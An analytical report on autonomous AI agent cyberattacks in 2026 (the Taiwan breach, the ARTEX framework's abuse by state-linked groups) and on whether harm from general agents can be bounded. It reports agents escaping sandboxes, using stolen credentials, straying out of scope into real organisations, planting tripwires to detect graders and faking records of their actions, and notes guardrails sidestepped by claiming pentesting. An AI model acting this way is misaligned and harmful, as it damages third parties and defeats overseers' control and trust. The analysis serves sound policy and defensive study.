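Dream's researchers could not determine which language model the agents used. TechRadar's *World first autonomous end to end AI attack against Taiwan* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, who said that the agents "invented nothing new". Every confirmed entry point relied on familiar flaws in authentication or APIs.

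The attribution to China is much weaker than the evidence of the attack. Dream did not name a group or the country attacked, and a Financial Times source identified Taiwan. SecureWorld reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the incident, while TechRadar says it refused to comment. Neither Taiwan nor Dream has confirmed where the attackers came from. The main public clue is their use of simplified Chinese, which, as OODA Loop's *China linked hacker shows AI capabilities in APAC attack* notes, usually points to mainland China. But a language does not show who employs a hacker, and anyone with a chatbot can now write it. The operators of exploit_agent, a framework Google reported on in November, spoke Russian, but Google has likewise not shown that they worked for a state.

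### Which attack was the first

Dream's researchers called the Taiwan operation the first observed end-to-end autonomous cyberattack on a government. SecureWorld strengthened the claim, using "confirmed" and "fully autonomous" in its headline. Other outlets weakened it. OODA Loop's summary used only "near-autonomous", and *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) called the operation one of the first documented cases.

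Hackers had breached governments with an agent's help before. GTG-1002 did so in 2025, in a campaign that Anthropic also called a first. Trend Micro, a Japanese security company, has since described a group it calls SHADOW-AETHER-040, which broke into six government bodies in Mexico between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Leaked conversations show that an AI agent helped the group from the first break-in through to moving within the networks. In some cases, the hackers stole the data they wanted.

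Dream's claim therefore depends on how little people did, which is the hardest part to check. Files can show which commands the agents ran, but not whether someone watched them or started each of the 12 waves by hand. Human approval may take only a few minutes, as in GTG-1002's campaign, and could easily leave no trace in an archive. Dream also has a commercial interest in governments worrying about such attacks. Lagonsin's wording is the safest of the four.

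### How ARTEX works

ARTEX, a framework for authorised penetration testing, became far more widely used than the system in Taiwan. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub on 26 July. The Wall Street Journal has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese engineer, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective in ordinary language. The software breaks the objective into smaller tasks and assigns them to specialised agents, which scan the target, look for weaknesses and try to exploit them with existing security tools. What they find determines what they try next. The operator can follow their progress on a web console and intervene.

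ARTEX offered anyone who could install it much of what GTG-1002's hackers had built for themselves. According to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*, Microsoft found that ARTEX could run a test from reconnaissance to data theft with little human interaction. But the public reports on ARTEX mostly do not establish how often the people behind a given attack intervened.

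ARTEX contains no language model, so the operator connects it to one, such as Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Grok or the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. An operator who loses access to one model can switch to another in the settings. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' installations, and that DeepSeek's Flash models were much more common than the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* quotes the bureau as saying that these models are capable, fairly cheap and have no observable guardrails if the operator presents the work as penetration testing. GTG-1002's hackers had used the same cover story, but the developer of the model they used was looking for suspicious patterns.

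Attackers still used American models. In one case, the attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code agents. In another, Amazon's decoy systems recorded the activity of AI agents between 3 October and 5 November. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, the agents were searching for credentials to commercial AI models, and their operators used stolen keys to run further searches at the key owners' expense. Amazon had only moderate confidence that these agents ran on ARTEX, and it could not verify their reported results on other systems.

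### Withdrawn in October and still in use

Autumn-27 took ARTEX off GitHub on 8 October, after reports that hackers were using it. In a statement, the developer denied any connection with the attacks and said ARTEX was for learning, research and authorised testing. The developer added that the project would become closed source and receive no more updates.

By then the code had been public for more than ten weeks, under a licence that allowed anyone to copy and change it. Other developers maintained their own versions, including an English translation. ReversingLabs, a company that checks software for tampering, examined 184 samples and sorted them into 11 families of modified copies, some renamed, such as AntiFox and ScopeWeaver. A developer cannot take back copies that others already have, a problem Meta had also faced with ChatBIT.

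Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that ThreatBook, a Chinese cybersecurity company, claimed ownership of ARTEX in November and began selling access to a paid edition, ARTEX Pro. It is unclear how this claim fits with Autumn-27's authorship, and Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

One ready-made ARTEX package contained a backdoor that let outsiders control the computer it ran on. It was downloaded about 9,000 times, according to a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, cited by YAC News. In early November, 62 installations visible from the internet were running the tampered version. The Alliance found no public report of anyone using the backdoor. If anyone did, the person directing an attack might not be the person who installed the software, and investigators would have to work out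 who was responsible.

### State-linked groups

On 21 October Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations since September. The targets included government, military, energy and semiconductor organisations. Most attempts failed, but in several that succeeded, the group gained administrator-level access to an organisation's cloud systems, sometimes less than three hours after first targeting it.

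The most serious case began at ConnectWise, whose software helps IT firms manage their clients' computers. Its Cloud Backup product had standing permission to enter customers' Microsoft 365 systems, which hold email and documents. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports that the hackers obtained the credentials this product used to identify itself. They could then try to enter customers' systems without an employee's password. The NotPetya attackers also reached their victims through a trusted supplier, but they destroyed data, whereas Storm-0940 mainly aims to steal it.

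The group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. Microsoft refers only to attempts, but some reports described them as breaches. Infosecurity Magazine, for example, wrote that the compromise "enabled access" to all the systems. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* adds that Huntress, a security company, identified at least 162 compromised systems, or about 7% of the total. The same article summarises several other campaigns, only some of which are linked to a state.

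| Attackers | What they attacked with ARTEX | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940 (China-aligned, according to Microsoft) | More than 2,250 ConnectWise customers | At least 162 compromised |
| Storm-0940, guessing passwords on 10–14 October | 327 accounts at eight organisations | No successful sign-in observed |
| Vapor Panda (a Chinese espionage group, according to CrowdStrike) | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |
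| A Chinese-speaking attacker with no public link to a state | Three South Korean banks | Exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people |
| A South Korean criminal gang | More than 90 organisations | Stole about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX; police arrested seven suspects |

Vapor Panda's known success rate is under 5%, though both that rate and the ConnectWise figure are minimums. A low rate matters less to attackers who can automate their attempts. With ARTEX, Vapor Panda targeted nearly seven times as many organisations as GTG-1002 had.

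The password guessing is the weakest evidence of what agents add, because an ordinary script could have done it. Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, an average of about 460 per account. The three-hour intrusions are better evidence, as is another case in which an agent started by searching GitHub for secrets that programmers had published by accident and five minutes later was taking data from a Microsoft service for storing passwords and keys.

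The South Korean gang is better evidence than GTG-1002 for Anthropic's prediction that less experienced groups would carry out large attacks, although some of the gang's members may already have been skilled hackers.

In November, Microsoft named six groups that had used ARTEX: Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon from China, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet from North Korea, and Storm-0940 and Storm-3358. The White House confirmed in December 2024 that Salt Typhoon, the best known of the six, had broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies, where it intercepted the calls of people in government and politics. Salt Typhoon was already a capable hacking group without ARTEX, which is free, so it probably uses the program to save time.

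Microsoft sees many sign-ins to its own cloud services, so it is well placed to connect attacks that share the same servers. ConnectWise accepted that a China-aligned group appeared to be responsible, but it relied partly on information from Microsoft, so its agreement is not independent confirmation.

ARTEX is very noisy, which is a serious disadvantage for spies. By default it does nothing to hide its bursts of requests, rapid retries and quick jumps from one stage of an attack to the next. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that frameworks of this kind "trade stealth for speed" and interact with almost everything they find. A group that hopes to read a ministry's email for years would normally avoid such conspicuous activity. The centre warned that later frameworks might be quieter, and the US Army had already asked for that in ECHOTRIBBLE.

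### What the FBI and CISA warned about

In its alert on ARTEX, issued on 13 November, the FBI said malicious use had begun by August and listed targets including banks, hospitals and defence companies. According to the bureau, ARTEX is particularly good at finding systems that receive little attention, such as supplier portals, old services and the servers behind mobile apps. A human attacker with limited time might skip these and attack the main website, but an agent can try them all.

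The alert also reported that, by early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles publicly accessible over the internet. This matches a count by the security company Check Point, which identified 2,557 systems that had hosted a console at some point, 1,608 of which were still publicly accessible. Some owners may have been testing their own networks, as the developer intended, so the figure is not a count of attackers. The FBI thought the total number of installations was probably higher, since many would be behind firewalls.

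CISA, the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency, followed on 30 November with *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which lists ARTEX alongside four similar frameworks: Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. CISA reported "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations, but did not blame any country for them. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies had been affected (Greig, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026).

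The frameworks run on models that anyone can rent or download, although CISA refers to them as "super intelligence (SI) agents". The agency found that they exploit the same weaknesses as before with the same methods, but attack more organisations, faster and by more routes. Most of its advice is therefore familiar: installing security updates, limiting what each account can do, dividing up networks and taking unnecessary systems off the internet. It also told organisations to watch for sudden bursts of activity, and to agree in advance who may cut off a system during an attack, since finding the right manager could easily take most of three hours.

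### The CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department

On 4 December, The New York Times reported, citing US officials, that hackers linked to China were probably behind several recent breaches of American government systems and had used ARTEX. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reports that the officials were quite confident that such hackers had broken into an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse public information. Officials and outside experts thought it likely that the hackers had used ARTEX against the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces use to share records. The Times also linked ARTEX to a suspected intrusion at the Agriculture Department. YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) reports that some of the intrusions remain unconfirmed.

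Before the New York Times report, TechRadar had reported that unidentified attackers, apparently using ARTEX, had stolen data from the CIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It also reported that the European Commission had shut down two staff applications, for personnel records and medical claims, after an attack that used ARTEX.

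The public evidence for China's role in the American breaches consists mostly of what unnamed officials told one newspaper. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* points out that the FBI's November alert did not connect ARTEX with the breaches or attribute them to China. Microsoft's findings about Storm-0940 don't show that the same group attacked the agencies. CISA's alert partly supports the claim about the software, since it confirms that hackers had used frameworks of this kind against federal agencies.

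Traces of ARTEX on a network would not identify the attacker, because Chinese and North Korean groups and a gang in South Korea have all used it. Custom malware can help investigators link attacks, but ARTEX is much less useful for this because it is free and has at least 11 families of copies. Investigators have to rely on other clues, such as the servers the attackers used and the data they looked for. The officials may well have such evidence, but they have not published it.

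China denied involvement. The Straits Times article *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* quotes a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, who said that China "consistently opposes and cracks down on hacking" and objected to political disinformation. CISA and the FBI declined to comment. President Trump did not dispute the report. "We spy on China, they spy on us," he said, adding that he thought America did it better.

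Investigators have also not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive from any of the systems. A US official told the Associated Press that the CIA breach involved no classified information and that the problem had been resolved. According to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, it is unclear whether this was more than the opportunistic probing seen in earlier Chinese campaigns, though specialists found it unusual to see so many intrusions at once. Software that tries known weaknesses on every system it can reach could produce such a cluster without anyone in Beijing planning it.

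## Does generality remove the basis for assuming bounded harm?

The developer of ARTEX knew which security tools the framework could run, but could not have predicted what its agents would do with them inside a particular ministry. Stuxnet's developers could have described every step of their worm's sabotage before they released it. That difference is the starting point for an argument about general-purpose agents, which goes roughly like this:

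1. People could trust a narrow system to do only limited harm because its engineers could list what it was able to do.
2. A general agent puts together new sequences of actions and carries its skills from one field to another, so nobody can write such a list for it.
3. Nothing else limits the harm as reliably as the list did.
4. Nobody can therefore assume that the harm from a general agent is bounded.

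The conclusion follows if the other three claims are true. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) gives one reason to think that nothing replaces the list. An armed drone that escapes its operators' control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so the paper compares a single runaway weapon to an industrial accident. An agent on a network needs neither and might copy itself. How far network controls and permissions can make up for this is a large, separate question. But the claims about narrow systems and general agents are also too strong as they stand.

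### Worst-case harm as a maximum

Let *m* be the model, *T* its tools, *A* the systems and accounts it can get at, and *t* the time it runs. Together they determine a set of outcomes the agent could bring about, *R*(*m*, *T*, *A*, *t*). If *h*(*o*) is the harm from an outcome *o*, the worst-case harm is the largest value of *h* anywhere in that set:

*H*(*m*, *T*, *A*, *t*) = max { *h*(*o*) : *o* in *R*(*m*, *T*, *A*, *t*) }

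A bound is a number *B* that someone can show, before the system runs, to be at least as large as *H*.

An analyst can find such a number without knowing *R* exactly, by describing a larger set that certainly contains *R* and looking at its worst member. For Project Maven's first software, the larger set was every way of attaching 38 labels to the objects in a video, and the worst member was a video with every label wrong. For an agent with a command line and an internet connection, the only set that certainly contains *R* is something like "whatever a skilled person could do from a computer", and nobody can put a useful number on its worst member.

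Harm can be bounded even when the set of possible outcomes is very large. There are far too many possible games of chess to list, but the worst a chess program can do is lose, because its moves affect only the game. A general agent's outcomes have much less in common, so it is hard to find one property that limits them all.

Testing can show that *H* is at least as great as the worst result so far, but it cannot set an upper limit, because each run reveals only one member of *R*. Extra tools, access or time can only enlarge *R*. A new model can enlarge or shrink it, so a department that replaces its models every few months, as the Pentagon plans to, repeatedly loses some of its test evidence.

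All this supports the claim that nobody has proved a bound on the harm, which is much weaker than the claim that the harm is unbounded. An agent that nobody has analysed may be incapable of serious harm, but without an analysis nobody can justify stating a limit. Dubber and Lazar make a stronger claim when they describe a credible path to catastrophe. That claim needs evidence about particular paths, and the lack of a proof isn't such evidence.

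### Narrow programs that did enormous damage

NotPetya, a worm released in 2017, did billions of dollars of damage with a short list of actions. Dubber and Lazar put the combined damage from NotPetya and WannaCry, another 2017 worm, at more than $14 billion. Each worm was only a few hundred kilobytes and could not adapt to what it found. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay about AI catastrophe in Breakthrough Journal, also points out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

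In the notation above, NotPetya's developers had fixed the set of tools it would use but had little idea of *A*, the machines it would reach. A list of actions limited the possible harm only when combined with a limit on where the program could act, such as Stuxnet's test for particular converters. So the claim that the list justified people's confidence in bounded harm is partly wrong, and some of that confidence was never justified.

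There is a strong case that the potential for harm depends on software's reach, whether or not the software is general. But a general agent can extend its own reach in ways a worm can't. NotPetya could spread only by the methods its developers had built in, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own way out of their sandboxes. ITWeb's *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* reports that they then used 14 Hugging Face credentials they had found exposed online. Before the test, nobody at OpenAI would have listed those credentials among the things the agents could reach.

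### Three tools or a command line

A model can act only through its tools, so the claim that nobody can list what a general agent might do is also too sweeping. Suppose a supply office lets an agent only look up part numbers, read stock levels, and queue orders for a person to approve. If the office checks the orders properly, about the worst a frontier model could do is fill the queue with absurd ones. The model may know how to attack a power station, but none of its tools gives it access to one.

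Adding a command line lets the agent type instructions for the computer to run. There are about 10^79 possible lines of 40 characters. Most are gibberish, but the rest include instructions to write and run new programs, so an agent with this one tool can make others. Programming agents such as Claude Code and hacking agents both depend on the command line. The short list that works for a supply office is therefore of little use to a cyber command that wants its agents to explore unfamiliar machines.

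Some tools are more general than they look. An agent that can only send messages can still ask the people who read them to act for it, and in AISI's tests Mythos 5 used messages to try to get strangers to run its code. OpenAI's package service was meant to deliver software, but the agents used it as a message board and a way out. Richard Ford of the security company Integrity360 told ITWeb that a restriction "only counts if it holds while an agent is actively probing it". The industry calls giving an agent more access than its task needs "excessive agency". The Open Worldwide Application Security Project moved it from sixth to third in its 2026 ranking of AI application risks.

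The same incident supports the idea that agents put together sequences of actions nobody planned. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* describes agents that planted hidden tripwires to detect the grader they thought was observing them, and shared the results with the others. They expected this might end their own runs. No operator had specified anything like it. Other agents refused to join what one of them called "clearly infrastructure hacking", so agents in similar circumstances behaved differently.

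Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* points out that more freedom to choose tools creates more paths between the goal people set and the outcome they get. A more accurate version of the claim would therefore be that nobody can list what a general model will do once it has a general tool. This version still applies to nearly every agent a state would want for hacking, but to far fewer agents that draft staff papers.

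### What 10 runs in 122 can predict

AISI's agents went out of scope in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8.2%. Suppose an operator made 50 more runs under the same conditions, each with the same chance of going wrong and none affecting the others. The probability of at least one out-of-scope run would be

1 − (1 − 10/122)^50 ≈ 1 − 0.014 = 0.986

or about 98.6%, and the operator should expect around four of them. A failure rate that looks tolerable for one run becomes a near-certainty over a few dozen, and a cyber command could easily launch 50 agents in a morning.

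In practice, the runs affect one another. Some of AISI's agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left for them. If failures cluster, the chance of seeing at least one is lower, but many are likely to occur at once when any do. That chance falls to 8.2% if all 50 runs succeed or fail together.

Failure rates also vary widely around the average. At Mythos 5's rate of 9 in 43, at least one failure in 50 runs is practically certain. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 1 in 35, the probability is about 77%. The other five models stayed in scope in all 44 of their runs, but that is too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. If their true rate were 6.6%, they would still complete 44 runs without a failure about one time in 20, and 50 further runs would include at least one failure about 97% of the time.

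These numbers measure how often agents leave their mandate, not how much harm follows. A brief scan of a stranger's server and an attempt to plant malicious code in public software each count as one run. A small sample will also usually miss rare disasters like NotPetya, a single release that did more damage than thousands of ordinary intrusions. An outcome that happens once in 1,000 runs had only an 11% chance of appearing in AISI's 122.

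The rate may not hold under other conditions either. In July, Anthropic searched its own tests and found that Claude had broken into real organisations in six of 141,006 runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one such break-in in 50 runs is about 0.2%. The same formula gives 0.2% or 98.6%, depending on whose tests and tasks the rate comes from. A military operator would need figures for its own agents, instructions and targets, and would probably classify those figures.

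### Into civilian infrastructure

If frequency can't establish how severe the harm could be, the alternative is to trace how exceeding a mandate just once could lead to very widespread harm. Breakthrough Journal also argues that anyone who warns of catastrophe should examine the actual path to it.

To cut off a city's electricity by mistake, an agent would have to get from its target into the systems that run the grid, know how to operate or break them, and act before engineers could take over by hand. Agents are reported to have done parts of this. Help Net Security reports that agents with no instruction to attack anything broke into Australian government computers and Hugging Face. Mythos Preview has completed an attack on simulated industrial controls, but only because AISI told it to. No agent is publicly known to have completed the whole sequence and interrupted power, fuel or water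 by exceeding its mandate.

Dubber and Lazar think states will aim agents at these services deliberately, because threatening to cut them off is a powerful way to coerce an opponent. An agent built for that purpose would already have the skills and perhaps the access, and could do enormous harm if it struck a wider area than its operators had chosen. This is a prediction about what states will want, but the state-linked groups that have used agents so far were mostly stealing data.

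A more direct way to cause widespread harm is to compromise companies that supply software to thousands of others. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel, who thinks agents would need to compromise only a few widely used providers to have a global effect. There is more evidence for this kind of attack than for an attack on the grid. Storm-0940 used one supplier's credentials to try to access thousands of customers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mention that OpenAI's agents also attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious software to it. The package that Mythos 5 published ran on only 15 systems, but a popular one that stayed up for a week could have reached far more.

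### An accident that looks like an attack

Suppose an American agent strays from another country's military network into that country's hospitals. This could start a conflict only if the victim considers the damage serious enough to require a response, traces it to the United States, and concludes that someone ordered it.

After the July break-in, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. As a commercial company, OpenAI had good reasons to admit responsibility quickly, but an intelligence service would have good reasons to keep quiet. If it did admit to an accident, a rival could reasonably doubt it, since a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The agent's own records might resolve that doubt, but an agent that deletes itself, as the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to do, could destroy the best evidence that its operators had not ordered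 the damage.

People have already suspected AI of causing ordinary faults. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control. International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Fox News that an unnamed technology industry contact believed superintelligence could be responsible. Investigations instead pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. The episode shows how fast such a story can spread, but Mullin also said he was 98% certain that the incidents were not cyberattacks, and the report doesn't mention him blaming another country.

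Governments have usually been slow to respond to intrusions. Washington and London took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, which left ample time to discover a mistake. Dubber and Lazar worry about a "cyber dead hand", an automated system that would strike back if an attack killed a country's leaders or cut them off. They expect it to appeal to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. Such a system would retaliate without that delay and without officials who might have doubts. No state is publicly known to have built one, or to have retaliated for what turned out to be an agent's accident, so escalation is the most speculative of the paths to wide harm.

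### Agents that copy themselves

A worm carries everything it needs in a small file. An agent also needs a language model, which each copy must either carry with it or call over the internet.

An agent that has to copy its model to each new machine would spread slowly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which takes about 22 hours to send over a 100-megabit connection. A compressed model with 8 billion parameters could be sent in about five minutes, but it would be much less capable at hacking. Dubber and Lazar suggest that an agent could split a large model across many machines, running the heavy parts on idle computers with powerful processors and leaving only tiny programs elsewhere. They admit that slow connections would badly affect such a system and expect it to lag a few years behind current technology. They answer the objection that defenders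 would notice the traffic by citing thefts of hundreds of gigabytes from large companies, including AT&T in 2024, that were not detected in time. But those thieves didn't also have to find a computer powerful enough to run a model and keep the model running there.

Calling a model remotely is easier, but it requires a provider. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that a commercial developer can monitor the activity and cut it off, and that open models remove this check but attackers must still pay for computing. He called these constraints "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", a network of hijacked computers. Stolen keys weaken the constraints, since attackers have already run agents at other people's expense, but the owner or developer can still cancel a key after noticing the theft.

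An agent needs a model to keep running, but an ordinary worm it has written may not. Researchers at the security firm Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to a victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. At least for now, an agent that exceeded its mandate by releasing a worm like NotPetya would therefore be more worrying than one that tried to copy itself.

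The US Army wants agents that can copy themselves to other devices, but it isn't known to have any. Self-copying programs have gotten out of control before. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* reports that security specialists have compared the Hugging Face attack to the Morris Worm of 1988, a student's program that disabled thousands of computers because it copied itself much more often than he had intended. The policy analyst Dean Ball is more worried about future attackers, who may deploy swarms on purpose and give them advantages that OpenAI's agents didn't have.

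### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, asked AI companies to slow down (main passages quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*). Amodei thought that a swarm more capable than OpenAI's agents, with "a similar level of misalignment", could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is at least 20 times the usual estimate for NotPetya. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, summarised his warning as a takeover in as little as six months. Amodei's 6 to 12 months run from March to September 2027, so it is too early to know whether he was right.

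Many security specialists were unconvinced. Numa Dhamani of iVerify told Sabin that a single takeover would be nearly impossible and very expensive because the internet is made up of different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea far-fetched and complained that anyone can invent such plots without explaining how they would happen. Sabin found few specifics in Amodei's account and noted that the agents Amodei was extrapolating from had been running without their safety classifiers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti was more sympathetic, expecting thousands of agents making merely adequate decisions at high speed to cause real disruption.

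Amodei's figure for the damage is easier to believe than the takeover. A swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses without controlling the whole internet if it disabled a few suppliers that banks, hospitals and airlines all use. But an estimate of that size needs a worked example, and the published passages don't provide one. Amodei's stronger point, quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, is that "we still only understand a tiny fraction of what goes on inside these models". If developers don't understand a model, they can't prove what it will never do. That is a good reason to say no bound on harm exists yet, but it doesn't show whether catastrophe is six months away or impossible.

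*International AI Safety Report 2026*, written before the summer's incidents, was more cautious. It judged that current systems could not yet escape human control permanently, though they were improving in relevant ways, and it recorded wide disagreement about how likely such an escape is. After the incidents, Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed them at Level 2 on a loss-of-control scale from 0 to 4, citing behaviour such as deception and taking resources without permission. A middle rating seems about right for agents that broke into real companies and were stopped within days.

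### Normal technology, with armies left out

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are probably the best-known critics of the catastrophic view. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is, much as better measurements settled whether the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth. They expect organisations to test a system on minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. In their example, if a robot stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

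This is a fair description of how a careful company behaves, but Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. Their optimism depends heavily on customers, regulators and public failures. A secret cyber programme has no customers and may conceal its failures. The Pentagon also told officials in its strategy that moving too slowly was the greater danger. Their essay is therefore not evidence that state agents are safe.

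In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan revisited their position in an essay. They argue that safety researchers assume an endless list of risks and therefore regard rogue agents as inherently catastrophic. They would rather identify specific risks and build defences against each one. They now consider cyberattacks urgent because agents can carry them out on their own, and they also list biological risks and military AI. They think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and are cautiously optimistic that such methods can keep up if companies invest in them.

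Kapoor and Narayanan's criticism is valid against anyone who infers catastrophe from a missing bound. A list of specific risks is also one of the best ways to decide what to spend money on. But it contains only the dangers people have thought of, so its worst entry can't serve as *B*. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, admit that they underestimated how quickly abilities could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, paid too little attention to accidents during testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

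Their one argument that bears directly on the size of the harm is that dangerous behaviour should show up early, in agents that are still incompetent, which gives people time to react. The summer's incidents fit this well, since they became public while the agents were bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. But the pattern will hold only as long as people notice the small failures. Some of OpenAI's agents were already faking records of their own actions, and a military service that detected such behaviour might not tell anyone else.

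Amodei and his critics Kapoor and Narayanan agree that agents might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible and that this calls for urgent action. Amodei wants to slow the growth of the models' abilities, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan would put more money and regulation into controlling the agents that companies already have.

### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether general ability requires a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each doing a defined task with limited resources in a limited time. One might translate a document, another design a part and another check the design. Together they could cover the whole range of human work, including the development of new services,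 without any single system pursuing an open-ended goal. Drexler accepted that people could still build such a system, but argued that they wouldn't need it to get the benefits.

He would restrict *T*, *A* and *t* in the formula for each service, however capable its model. The agent in the supply office is such a service, and Project Griffin's design comes fairly close. The US Army could not build ECHOTRIBBLE this way without giving up much of what it wants, because the agent has to find its own route through unfamiliar systems.

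The Hugging Face case is a useful test of Drexler's idea. Each of OpenAI's agents had a narrow, well-defined task, but hundreds of them attacked another company, so defining the task did not limit what they did to complete it. But Drexler also called for limits on resources and time, and OpenAI's resource limits failed when the agents escaped their sandboxes. Agents that could work longer were also more likely to use the message board, which suggests that he was right to care about time.

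His proposal deals less well with combinations of services. GTG-1002 built an espionage campaign from tasks that each looked harmless, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already described how an attacker can assemble a phishing attack the same way. People who combine services themselves can examine the combination before running it, but when a general agent combines them, it is hard to predict from the limits on each service what the agent will build.

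## Limits that do not depend on the model being narrow

Nobody can list everything a general agent with a command line might do. People can still restrict which machines it can reach, make it wait for approval, test it, control who runs the model and prepare for the damage. The argument's third step was that nothing limits harm as reliably as the old list of actions did. A limit would disprove that only if it held whatever the model tried.

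### Access

Permissions come closest to a limit that works however capable the model is. When an agent requests a file from a database, ordinary code checks whether the agent's account may read it, then returns the file or an error. The code works the same way for a spam filter and a frontier model, and an agent can't persuade it to make an exception. It is safest to give each agent its own account, which can open only what the task requires and expires when the task should be over. Lending the agent an employee's password is easier, but most employees can open far more than any one task requires.

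In several of the 2026 incidents, people had left the access open, but OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes. Any boundary that lets some things through needs software to decide which, and hacking agents are good at finding flaws in software. Cutting the connection entirely removes that weakness, although Stuxnet probably crossed an air gap on a USB stick.

A cyber command has a harder problem because it sends its agent into a network it doesn't control. It could keep the agent on its own servers and pass all traffic through a gateway that allows only listed addresses. This would stop an agent from attacking the wrong company at the outset, as Opus 4.7 did. But once the agent controls a machine inside the target network, it can use that machine to contact others. The gateway handles only messages to the one permitted address, so it can't distinguish an agent exploring the target from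 one using the target to reach a hospital. ECHOTRIBBLE would run on the target's own machines, so its traffic might never pass through an American gateway.

### Human approval at machine speed

Whether people can keep up with a machine depends on what they have to approve. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take 167 hours, which seven reviewers on duty at all times could finish in about a day. But a group of agents taking three actions a second would take 10,800 in an hour, and reviewing each for ten seconds would require 30 people working without a break. Operators therefore require approval only at a few important points, as GTG-1002's operators did, and leave the steps in between to the agents.

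Research on how people use these gates is not very encouraging. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve about 93% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness, but people can easily stop reading requests when they approve nearly all of them. Anthropic also found that new users let Claude act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, so they had partly replaced approving actions in advance with supervising Claude as it worked. They were mostly programmers who could undo a mistake, whereas military commanders often can't.

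In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran an experiment closer to military work. They had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly too suspicious of it, while those who knew a little tended to trust it too much. The effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course could lead a reviewer to trust AI too much.

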